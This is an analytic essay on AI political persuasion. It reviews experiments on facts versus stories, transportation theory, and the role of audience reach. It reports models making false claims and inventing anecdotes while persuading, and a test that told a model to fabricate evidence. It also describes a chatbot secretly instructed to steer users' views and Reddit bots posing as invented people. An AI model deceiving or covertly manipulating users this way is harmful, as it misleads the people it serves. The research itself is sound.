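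The content of the chats may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Motivational interviewing resembles deep canvassing, which produced few claims and performed worst of the eight prompts. If a conversation persuades mainly by making room for more facts, a chat made up largely of questions might do no better than a short message packed with arguments. The result from Argyle and colleagues would then be compatible with the view that facts persuade, and it is harder to reconcile with theories that credit rapport or personal attention.

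### Persuasion and accuracy

A model that persuades by supplying facts can also persuade with false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web access score every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

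Accuracy fell when the models tried hardest to inform. In the third experiment, the share of accurate claims was as follows:

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% |

The same trade-off appeared elsewhere. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing among draft replies made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

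In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. In their commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know".

It is not clear that the false claims made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think they were more likely a by-product of producing so many claims. When they told the large model Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt (−0.73 percentage points, which could be due to chance). This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The effect of training models on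 successful conversations is also consistent with their view, since it made the models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

The researchers also found that inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, each accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 pp more persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with almost none. This conflicts with the later experiments on expert persuaders, in which false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Both analyses are correlational, and in the earlier one the least accurate models may have been less persuasive for other reasons.

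These accuracy figures probably miss invented anecdotes. The storytelling prompt instructed models to describe a person they had recently spoken to online. No such person existed, but a fact-checker cannot check an anecdote about an unnamed stranger.

### Where the number of claims falls short as an explanation

Persuasion must depend on what a model's claims are about as well as how many it makes, because some prompts produced many factual claims without making models more persuasive. In the third experiment, the norms prompt led models to make 7.6 more claims per conversation than the basic prompt did. At 0.30 pp per claim, that should have made them about 2.3 pp more persuasive, but they were 0.9 pp less persuasive. The prompt asked for figures on local support and endorsements from respected people, which may be weaker reasons to favour a policy than evidence about what it would do.

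The results for the storytelling prompt were similar. Models given this prompt made 2.6 more claims than those given the basic prompt but were 0.8 pp less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The facts may have been background details in an anecdote rather than evidence for the policy. Or the stories may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra facts, in which case storytelling itself would have reduced persuasion even if the prompt's average effect was zero.

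Comparisons between models raise the same difficulty. Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved it by 15.5 pp. The number of claims also explains only a small part of the gain from choosing among draft replies. The 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp improvement, so most of it must have come from something else, such as the relevance of an argument or the way the model put it. The model choosing the replies may well have been selecting for better rhetoric.

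Extra claims also seem to add less as they accumulate. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt, for a gain of 2.8 pp, or 0.16 pp per extra claim, which is about half the average rate. If the returns keep shrinking, a model that already supplies 30 facts may gain more from presenting them better than from adding another.

Besides the request for facts, the information prompt included instructions to break complex points into simple ones, use analogies, deal with common misconceptions and write with authority. Any of these techniques could have contributed to the prompt's success, and a good teacher or storyteller would use several of them.

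### What the storytelling prompt can and cannot show

A person who says "my father nearly died on that crossing" speaks from experience and vouches for the story, but a model has no experiences of its own. The participants had read in the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, and many will have given little weight to a chatbot's report of what a stranger told it online. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that techniques such as storytelling may be at a particular disadvantage when an AI uses them, for instance because people see AI as less empathic. They add that their results do not show that these techniques are less effective in general.

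The stories were also short and broken up, because the prompt asked for a brief one and the model had to fit it around questions, facts and replies to whatever the participant had just written. A story needs some uninterrupted time to build tension, and it gets very little when the chatbot stops after a few sentences to ask about the reader's own experiences. The experiments did not establish that the stories were good, although Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* described the less persuasive bots as including "those that tell good stories". Participants rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation, how much they had learned, how strong the arguments were and whether they had felt understood. They did not fill in the Transportation Scale or anything like it, so it is unknown whether the stories absorbed anyone.

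The choice of outcome may also have favoured facts. Participants gave their opinions of a policy straight after the conversation, when any statistics were still fresh. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, but the researchers did not report this separately for each prompt. If people remember a story after they have forgotten the figures, these results would not show it. Persuasion can also aim to make people act, and information that changes their opinions does not reliably do that.

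The newest models in the experiments date from spring 2025. The later contest with expert persuaders used newer models, but all six were told to supply information in its opinion experiments, so it doesn't show how well newer models would persuade with stories instead.

However, the evidence is strong that short anecdotes add little in a chat about policy. Thousands of people talked to a model that had the storytelling prompt, and the upper end of the interval around its effect is a gain of less than half a percentage point over the basic prompt. The mixed prompt, which let models combine stories with facts, was less persuasive than the information prompt alone. A longer and more skilful story would have to move opinion about 2.3 percentage points further than these anecdotes did to match a model instructed to supply facts.

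## The view that stories persuade in a way arguments do not

Supporters of this view accept that facts change the minds of people who are willing to consider them, but they are more interested in people who resist. A voter who wants the night ferry closed can object to each fact. The story of Ines and her father gives that voter less to dispute, because it describes one night on the water and leaves the conclusion to the reader. Psychologists developed this idea by studying human-written stories, long before language models could write stories.

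### Transportation theory

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) pointed out that persuasion researchers had concentrated on openly persuasive messages, although people spend far more time with novels, films and songs than with advertisements or editorials. They borrowed the idea of transportation from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who had compared the reader to a traveler who leaves home, loses touch with some of it, and returns slightly changed.

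According to the theory, readers absorbed in a story find it harder to recall facts about the real world, including facts that contradict the story. They also feel real emotions, even about events they know are invented.

Green and Brock suggested three ways this state could change beliefs. The reader may raise fewer objections. The imagined events may come to feel like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. The reader may also grow attached to the characters, whose experiences and opinions then have more influence.

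None of these involves weighing an argument. The leading theories of persuasion at the time held that people either thought a message through or relied on shallow cues and simple rules. Someone thinking through the case for the ferry would compare it with what else they knew about the island and the county's budget, whereas someone absorbed in the crossing would think mainly about the crossing. Green and Brock found some support for treating absorption and careful thought as separate processes. People who enjoy thinking hard usually respond more to the quality of arguments, but in these experiments they were no more absorbed in the stories or influenced by them than other people.

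### The original experiments

Green and Brock ran four experiments with students. In the first three, the students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. They filled in the Transportation Scale, then answered questions about matters the story implied but never stated, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised.

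The more absorbed half of the students gave answers closer to the story's implications. In the third experiment, which had 274 participants, the two halves differed by about 0.3 standard deviations on how common they thought violence was. The difference in answers about psychiatric patients was clear only when the researchers combined all three experiments. Presenting the story as news, fiction or a dream made no consistent difference.

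These results show a correlation, which could have other causes. Students who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more gripping. To check, Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before they read the story, and found that these beliefs did not predict absorption. But imaginative students might still be more easily absorbed in a story and more easily influenced.

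A better test is to change how absorbed readers are, but this proved difficult. Telling students to imagine themselves as the victim's sister did not reliably increase absorption. Asking them to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade pupil reduced it only slightly, and several students said they had become caught up in the story and forgotten the task.

The fourth experiment used a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe. Each resists the urge to kill the other, and a pilot rescues them. This time the word search did reduce absorption.

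| Group | Transportation (15 to 105) | Agreement with beliefs the story implied (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No story, or an unrelated one | not applicable | 4.50 |
| Read while looking for difficult words | 58.97 | 4.65 |
| Read normally | 63.81 | 4.86 |

Among normal readers, the story raised agreement with statements such as "A person should lay down their life for their best friend" by 0.36 points, equivalent to 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The word search removed more than half of that effect.

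This is good evidence that absorption contributes to persuasion, but the word search may have stopped people from taking in the story. Students who did the search remembered slightly less of it. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). The difference remained significant when they adjusted instead for how much of the story students mentioned in their own words.

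Other research has measured absorption without trying to change it. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, for example, 152 students read about a gay man at a college reunion, and those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic. Absorption may have made the story seem more realistic, or its realism may have helped absorb them.

### Why an absorbed reader might object less

Green and Brock drew on a proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that people initially believe whatever they read and need extra effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader has less attention for that effort and less desire to interrupt the story. Stories also give readers few reasons to be critical, because they usually imply their lessons and people read them for entertainment.

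Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, add that people resist arguments partly to protect their self-image, because giving way means admitting a mistake and can make them feel manipulated. If a campaigner argues that immigrants are only a small share of the population, a listener can reply that they will still compete for jobs, but an account of one immigrant's life is harder to contradict.

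Counterarguing is hard to measure in people reading a story. When Green and Brock asked students to list their thoughts, the students wrote comments such as "Horrifying", which the researchers could not classify as agreement or disagreement. So in the second experiment, the researchers asked students to go back through the text and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half of the students circled 4.1 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled 10.5.

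This fits the theory, but noticing false notes may also keep people from becoming absorbed. With 69 students, the experiment was too small to establish whether having fewer objections changed their beliefs.

More recent research suggests that readers don't simply forget the real world. Green and Appel describe experiments in which viewers' attention rose and fell during a film and was most focused at suspenseful moments. In another study, the most absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. A story may therefore persuade partly by reminding people of their own experiences. If those experiences contradict the story, the reader may become critical and lose interest. A voter whose mother once needed the night ferry might be drawn in by Ines's story, while one who had always seen the boat half empty might start to argue with it.

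### Identification with characters

A reader who identifies with Ines thinks about the closure as someone whose father may need the boat. Green and Appel cite several studies in which identification helped explain why a story changed attitudes. Characters can also be role models. People are most likely to want to resemble characters who are intelligent and attractive, and may copy behaviour that works out well for those characters.

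Green and Brock used a simpler measure, how favourably readers rated the characters. In the third experiment, students who were more absorbed rated the murdered girl about 6 points higher on a 60-point scale. But liking the characters helped explain absorption's link to only one of the beliefs tested, that crime does not pay.

### How large the effects are on average

In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016), Braddock and Dillard pooled studies that compared people who received a story with a control group, and reported the results as correlations (*r*). If the two groups are the same size, the formula *d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²) converts a correlation to standard deviations.

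*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis of film, television, radio and podcasts. It includes 63 comparisons between a story and either no message or an unrelated one.

| Outcome | 2016 analysis (*r*) | 2016 analysis (SD) | 2025 analysis (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitude | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
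| Intention | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Both analyses found that stories persuade, and that they affect behaviour as well as opinion. The 2016 figure for behaviour is the least certain because it comes from only five studies with 978 participants.

The effects are moderate. On the ferry scale, 0.28 SD is 7 percentage points. The AI models in the contest with expert persuaders moved opinion by about 13 points, mostly with facts. The topics and audiences were too different for an exact comparison, but the average story is clearly not irresistibly persuasive.

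The effects also seem to be smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average of 0.32 SD in laboratory experiments and 0.11 SD in field experiments (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.30). *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 SD. Audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not, which is discouraging for storytelling by language models because their stories are usually text.

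### Stories compared with facts and statistics

Comparing a story with no message can show that stories persuade, but not that they persuade better than arguments. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent information. Stories had an average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so stories could be much more persuasive than plain information or no more persuasive at all. For beliefs alone, the estimated advantage was almost exactly zero.

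Whether stories persuade better may depend on the outcome measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, concludes that statistics are better at changing beliefs and attitudes, and stories at changing intentions. The proposed explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. However, across 14 experiments that tested people both immediately and after a delay, stories had a larger effect than other messages on attitudes and intentions, but not on beliefs.

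Such comparisons often fail to separate the effect of a story's form from the effect of its content. The ferry story contains a sick father, fog and a broken engine, none of which appears in the list of facts. If readers of the story support the ferry more strongly, they may be responding to a frightening detail that the other group never saw.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, separated the information in a story from its other effects. They asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies. For each company, participants saw an analyst's positive or negative recommendation, either alone or with a short story that supported it. In some cases, the researchers then told them the recommendation was about a different company, which made both it and the story worthless as evidence.

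After this correction, a recommendation on its own still shifted people's estimates by about 1 percentage point, while one with a story shifted them by 4.2 points. The difference cannot be a sensible response to extra information, because the story no longer provided any. The researchers think people had pictured the company and could not fully undo the impression. About a third of the average effect came from participants who said the story had not influenced them.

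But the difference disappeared when the researchers used more neutral stories, so it depended on details that made the company seem good or bad. The experiment supports the idea that vivid material can influence people without persuading them by argument, but it does not show that plot or suspense matters.

### How long the effects last

A story that was only as persuasive as a list of facts at first would still have more influence in the end if its effect lasted longer. Rahmani and colleagues found that stories had an average effect of 0.27 SD when measured immediately and 0.20 SD when measured between a week and two years later. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two averages came largely from different studies, and almost all the studies that measured effects both soon after a story and much later found that they had declined.

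The best evidence that the effects of stories fade more slowly than those of statistics comes from *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022). The study asked 985 people to estimate, for each of three products, the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. For one product, they saw a statistic, such as 4 out of 13 reviews being positive. For another, they read a single review that described the customer's experience. In one example, a man goes to a restaurant where the sushi falls apart and the waiter is rude. For the third, they received no extra information. Everyone made their estimates immediately and again the next day.

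| Type of information | Immediate shift (pp) | Shift after one day (pp) | People who recalled it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 61% |

Statistics had a slightly larger effect than stories at first, but a day later stories had more than twice the effect of statistics. In the version published in 2024, Graeber and colleagues reported that the effect fell by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. They counted a participant's recall as correct if the participant remembered both whether the information was a story or a statistic and whether it was favourable.

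The researchers attribute the gap to interference between similar memories. One set of review figures is easily confused with another, but few other memories resemble that of Justin's bad sushi. Two further experiments support this explanation: the gap widened when people had to consider more products, and statistics had a more lasting effect when people had to imagine a typical review to go with them. A persuader might therefore make a fact more memorable by attaching it to a scene, without replacing it with a story.

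The slower decline does not always help the reader, since a single review is weaker evidence than thirteen. It is unclear how far the result applies to political persuasion. The experiment lasted one day, and its stories were six or seven sentences long. Its statistics were bare numbers about imaginary products, whereas a chatbot explains why its facts matter. Conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments kept more than a third of their effect after a month, while the statistics about reviews kept only 27% after a day. The experiments measured different outcomes, but facts that form part of an argument may be much easier to remember than isolated figures.

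### Exchanging stories on the doorstep

Political canvassers have tested stories on people with strong views. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers in South Florida told voters stories about transgender people and asked the voters about times when others had judged them for being different. The conversations had several other features, so the experiment could not show that the stories caused the drop in prejudice.

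Kalla and Broockman followed it with three experiments involving 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories and the listening reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 SD, and the effect lasted at least four months.

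The other two experiments concerned transgender people. Face-to-face conversations again had an effect of 0.08 SD, and telephone calls had an effect of 0.04 SD. In one version, canvassers showed a video of someone else's story instead of telling or asking for personal stories. This also reduced prejudice, so a story can work even when the person delivering it did not live it.

An effect of 0.08 SD is only 2 percentage points on the ferry scale, but it lasted on a subject where the arguments had failed. By comparison, the AI's effect on less entrenched policy opinions in the contest with expert persuaders was 1.9 points about ten months later.

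The first experiment cannot separate the effect of the stories from that of the non-judgmental listening, because canvassers used both or neither. But skilled listening added nothing to persuasion in the experiments with video conversations, which suggests that the stories were important in the first experiment. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later tested different kinds of story exchange separately. Hearing about the experiences of someone from the group was enough for a lasting effect, and asking voters to recall similar experiences of their own added nothing.

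These results are compatible with the poor performance of the deep canvassing prompt in the 2025 experiments. The models in those experiments discussed policies in general rather than prejudice against a group, and they were not instructed to tell another person's story.

### What the theory predicts for models

If transportation theory is right, a model that recounts the same events more skilfully should persuade more people. The Jury Expert (2011), a publication on trial advocacy, makes this prediction about human storytellers, some of whom create more vivid images than others and can make even a trivial story seem epic.

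The ice-floe experiment gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Reading normally instead of searching for difficult words raised transportation by about a third of a point on each seven-point question, and raised agreement by the equivalent of 3.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The storytelling prompt was only 2.3 points less persuasive than the information prompt. A model could close that gap if better writing raised transportation as much as dropping the word search did, and if opinions on policy moved as easily as students' views about loyalty. Neither is certain.

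The theory also predicts that a good story's advantage over arguments should be greatest among people who would otherwise argue back, and should grow in the weeks after they read it. A story that contradicts itself should persuade less, because readers who notice the contradictions become less absorbed. Labelling the story as fiction should make little difference, so a model would not need a true story to change what people believe about the real world.

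## The view that reaching an audience matters more than technique

Several researchers argue that the difficulty of finding an audience limits a persuader's influence more than lack of skill does. Most experiments on AI persuasion avoid this problem by paying people to take part. Outside a study, a persuader has to reach people before a story or a list of facts can change their minds.

### Reach and technique in one formula

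A campaign's total influence is the product of four factors:

*Total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per person who engages × share of the effect that lasts*

Suppose a campaign to save a night ferry has a chatbot text 100,000 voters, and 1.7% reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the gap between laboratory results and real life, reports that response rate for one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections. The other figures here are invented. If chatting raises support by 10 percentage points among those who reply, and 40% of that gain lasts until the vote, the campaign gains 100,000 × 0.017 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 68 supporters.

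| Method | Share who engage | Effect (pp) | Share that lasts | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.7% | 10 | 40% | 68 |
| More persuasive chatbot | 1.7% | 15 | 40% | 102 |
| Short advert | 60% | 1 | 40% | 240 |

The advert is a tenth as persuasive as the first chatbot but gains more than three times as many supporters. To gain that many if its reply rate stayed the same, the chatbot would need an effect of about 35 points.

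Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the total, so reach matters more only if it varies more than the other factors. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that it does. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Consistent with this, the best of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments was only about one and a half times as persuasive as the worst.

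One weakness of the formula is that it treats the factors as independent. People who reply to a political text may be unusually hard or easy to persuade. Technique can also affect reach, if a good opening keeps someone reading who would otherwise have stopped.

### Finding people who will listen

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

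The researchers first tested acceptance, or how much a message persuades the people who receive it. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video on the same subject, or watched an unrelated video. The video on fees showed a teacher describing excellent students who could not afford college. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects were about 0.2 points. In a second experiment, on three policies, campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds persuaded people at least as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

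A person telling a true story on video therefore matched a chatbot. But the chatbots were instructed to build rapport and show compassion rather than to supply as many facts as possible, and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words. The newer models in the contest with expert persuaders wrote nearly 2,000 words, so the result may not apply to them.

Chen and colleagues simulated the cost of getting voters to pay attention and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But a campaign can easily buy more adverts, whereas getting more people to talk to a chatbot is much harder.

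A test on Facebook shows how hard it is to reach an audience. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, describes a Facebook advert in which Yale researchers offered a dollar to anyone willing to discuss politics with an AI. The advert reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, exchanged at least two rounds of messages. People ignore most online adverts, so this does not show that they particularly dislike talking to AI.

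Other research suggests many people dislike the idea of being contacted by a campaign's chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a hypothetical contact from a campaign. They varied whether a person or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. People found chatbots less acceptable than human campaigners and more threatening to their freedom to form opinions. They also said they would be more likely to avoid the campaign in future. They disapproved similarly of outreach that openly aimed to persuade.

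However, willingness to take part was not among the five outcomes on which chatbots did consistently worse in both countries. People may dislike the practice but still reply to a message.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience and could try to influence it quietly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

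The participants spent four weeks using a chatbot that the researchers had built to resemble commercial ones. It could search the web, speak and import a user's preferences from another chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The other 1,738 people used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

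The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise UBI at most once in a conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the subject fitted naturally. For instance, someone who asked about automation and jobs might read that UBI was one possible response. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday questions about work and money offer openings to mention it. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

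Even so, the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see it mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, and the chatbot had raised UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

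| Effect on opinion of UBI | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07 SD). Weekly surveys showed no clear effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

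Some users noticed the persuasion anyway. The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 SD). The group did not use it less during the experiment, but a company whose chatbot tried harder to persuade users might lose customers.

### How much of the gap comes from low exposure

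The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of stealth persuasion. It is tempting to blame this on the 40% who never saw a mention of UBI, since nothing could have persuaded them. If exposure were the whole explanation, the effect on those who did see one should be as large as that of the open conversation:

*0.034 SD ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD per exposed person*

This is still only about a sixth of 0.36 SD. Velez and colleagues estimate slightly more, 0.068 SD, because they counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued the side it was supposed to. The share of people who had at least one such conversation was 51 percentage points higher in the stealth group, and 0.034 ÷ 0.51 is about 0.067, which matches their figure apart from rounding. Both calculations assume that the secret instructions affected opinions only through these conversations.

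Low exposure therefore explains at most a twofold difference. A five- or sixfold difference remains between the people the chatbot reached covertly and those who had the open conversation.

When the researchers had the same two models argue openly about UBI with a separate group of people, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD, so weak models are not the reason.

The covert mentions were weak. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences about UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. More mentions did not seem to help. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier chats had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

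A similar secret instruction worked better when people focused on the subject. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably. Their opinions of it improved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

Forgetting may explain some of the rest, because participants gave their views immediately after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after a covert mention. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

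The experiment is good evidence that success in a paid conversation does not carry over to ordinary chatbot use. It is weaker evidence that reach matters more than technique, because most of the gap remained among people the message had reached. These people needed a more developed message and a reason to attend to it. A well-told story might provide both, but the chatbot could not tell one in two sentences.

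The results also depend on choices a real company might not make. A company could use post-training to make its model more persuasive, or have the model draw on slanted sources. But opinion on a party-political issue would probably be harder to move than opinion on UBI, and nobody would pay ordinary users to hold ten conversations a week.

### The missing effects in real elections

Tadepalli argues that if models could persuade voters as well outside studies as in them, the results should be visible by now. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If their adverts had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

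Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one of them, the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI." Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. In the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations.

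Foreign influence campaigns have had trouble finding an audience too. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that studies test "easy-mode persuasion", which gives the model advantages that a canvasser at the door lacks. The participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the model as a trustworthy source.

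The election results are weak evidence about persuasion. Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts, and most laboratory studies that found large effects tested conversations rather than adverts. The text campaigns could not have produced a visible swing even if the chatbots were very persuasive with the few people who replied. If 1.7% of voters reply and support rises by 10 points among them, overall support rises by 0.17 points, far less than a four-point polling error. The record of influence operations is also incomplete, because it includes only those that OpenAI caught.

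Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points to an experiment outside the laboratory, which Zurich researchers ran secretly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The AI accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. They also invented personal histories, with one posing as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This suggests that personal claims can work for an AI when readers think a person is making them, although the accounts also made arguments, which may explain some of their success. But people on this forum have already agreed to listen, so the AI accounts did not have to find an audience.

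Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects and places current AI between an average person and an average professional in persuasion. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships. By this definition, finding an audience is a persuasive skill, so reach is partly a matter of technique.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also treats persuasiveness as the easy part, arguing that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The second claim does not fit the experiments with expert persuaders very well, because the AI persuaded nearly half of a policy's initial opponents to support it, at least temporarily. Simon's point about attention is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues made the same point about their own 2025 results, warning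 that people might not keep up demanding political discussions outside a survey.

The usual reply is that people now go to chatbots by themselves, so nobody has to seek them out. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow for this reason. But politics is a small part of what people ask chatbots about. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in late September 2026, just before the midterms. Conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote about 0.01%. Broader conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75%. With enough users, even half a per cent is a lot of people, but they are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

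### Whether people would choose a story

People who expect stories to matter can accept most of this evidence and still draw a different conclusion. Green and Brock pointed out that people spend far more time with stories than with openly persuasive messages. Better storytelling could therefore increase both the share of people who engage with a message and its effect on each of them.

In the ferry example, suppose the campaign offers its 100,000 voters a serial about Ines and her passengers instead of a chat, and 20% follow it. Even if the serial raises their support by only 3 points, and 40% of the effect lasts, the campaign gains 240 supporters, as many as it did with the advert. These figures are also invented, but they show how a story could persuade less than a chatbot full of facts and still have more influence.

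Fiction can try to persuade readers without the openly persuasive aim that people disliked in the experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch. A story that follows the same characters for hours would also have far more time to develop a message than two sentences in a chat about something else.

Most people never hear of most novels, and a model that made good fiction easier to produce would add to the competition for readers. A gripping story may keep its readers, but a publisher or platform often decides whether they see it at all. Readers can also choose stories that suit the views they already have. For example, a voter who wants a ferry service closed may have little interest in a serial about its heroic crew.

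It is also hard to decide how much persuasion to put in the story. People who came for entertainment may leave if every chapter is about the county's transport budget, but a story that keeps the ferry in the background may have as little effect as the chatbot's passing mentions of UBI.

Long exposure might help, but its effects are hard to measure. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that a short article or video clip could affect opinions for up to a week. They calculated that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media add up would take an unrealistically large number of participants. The weekly surveys on UBI showed no build-up, although the exposures in that experiment were very small.

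Fiction made with AI already includes novels, serial videos and chatbots that play a character in a story the user helps to invent. Audience figures would help to estimate how many people choose these, but not whether their beliefs change as a result. No study seems to link voluntary use of any of them to a change in belief. Role-play chatbots are especially interesting because they combine a story with a conversation. But the user largely decides what the story is about, so a covert persuader might have to wait as long for an opening as the chatbot in the UBI experiment did.

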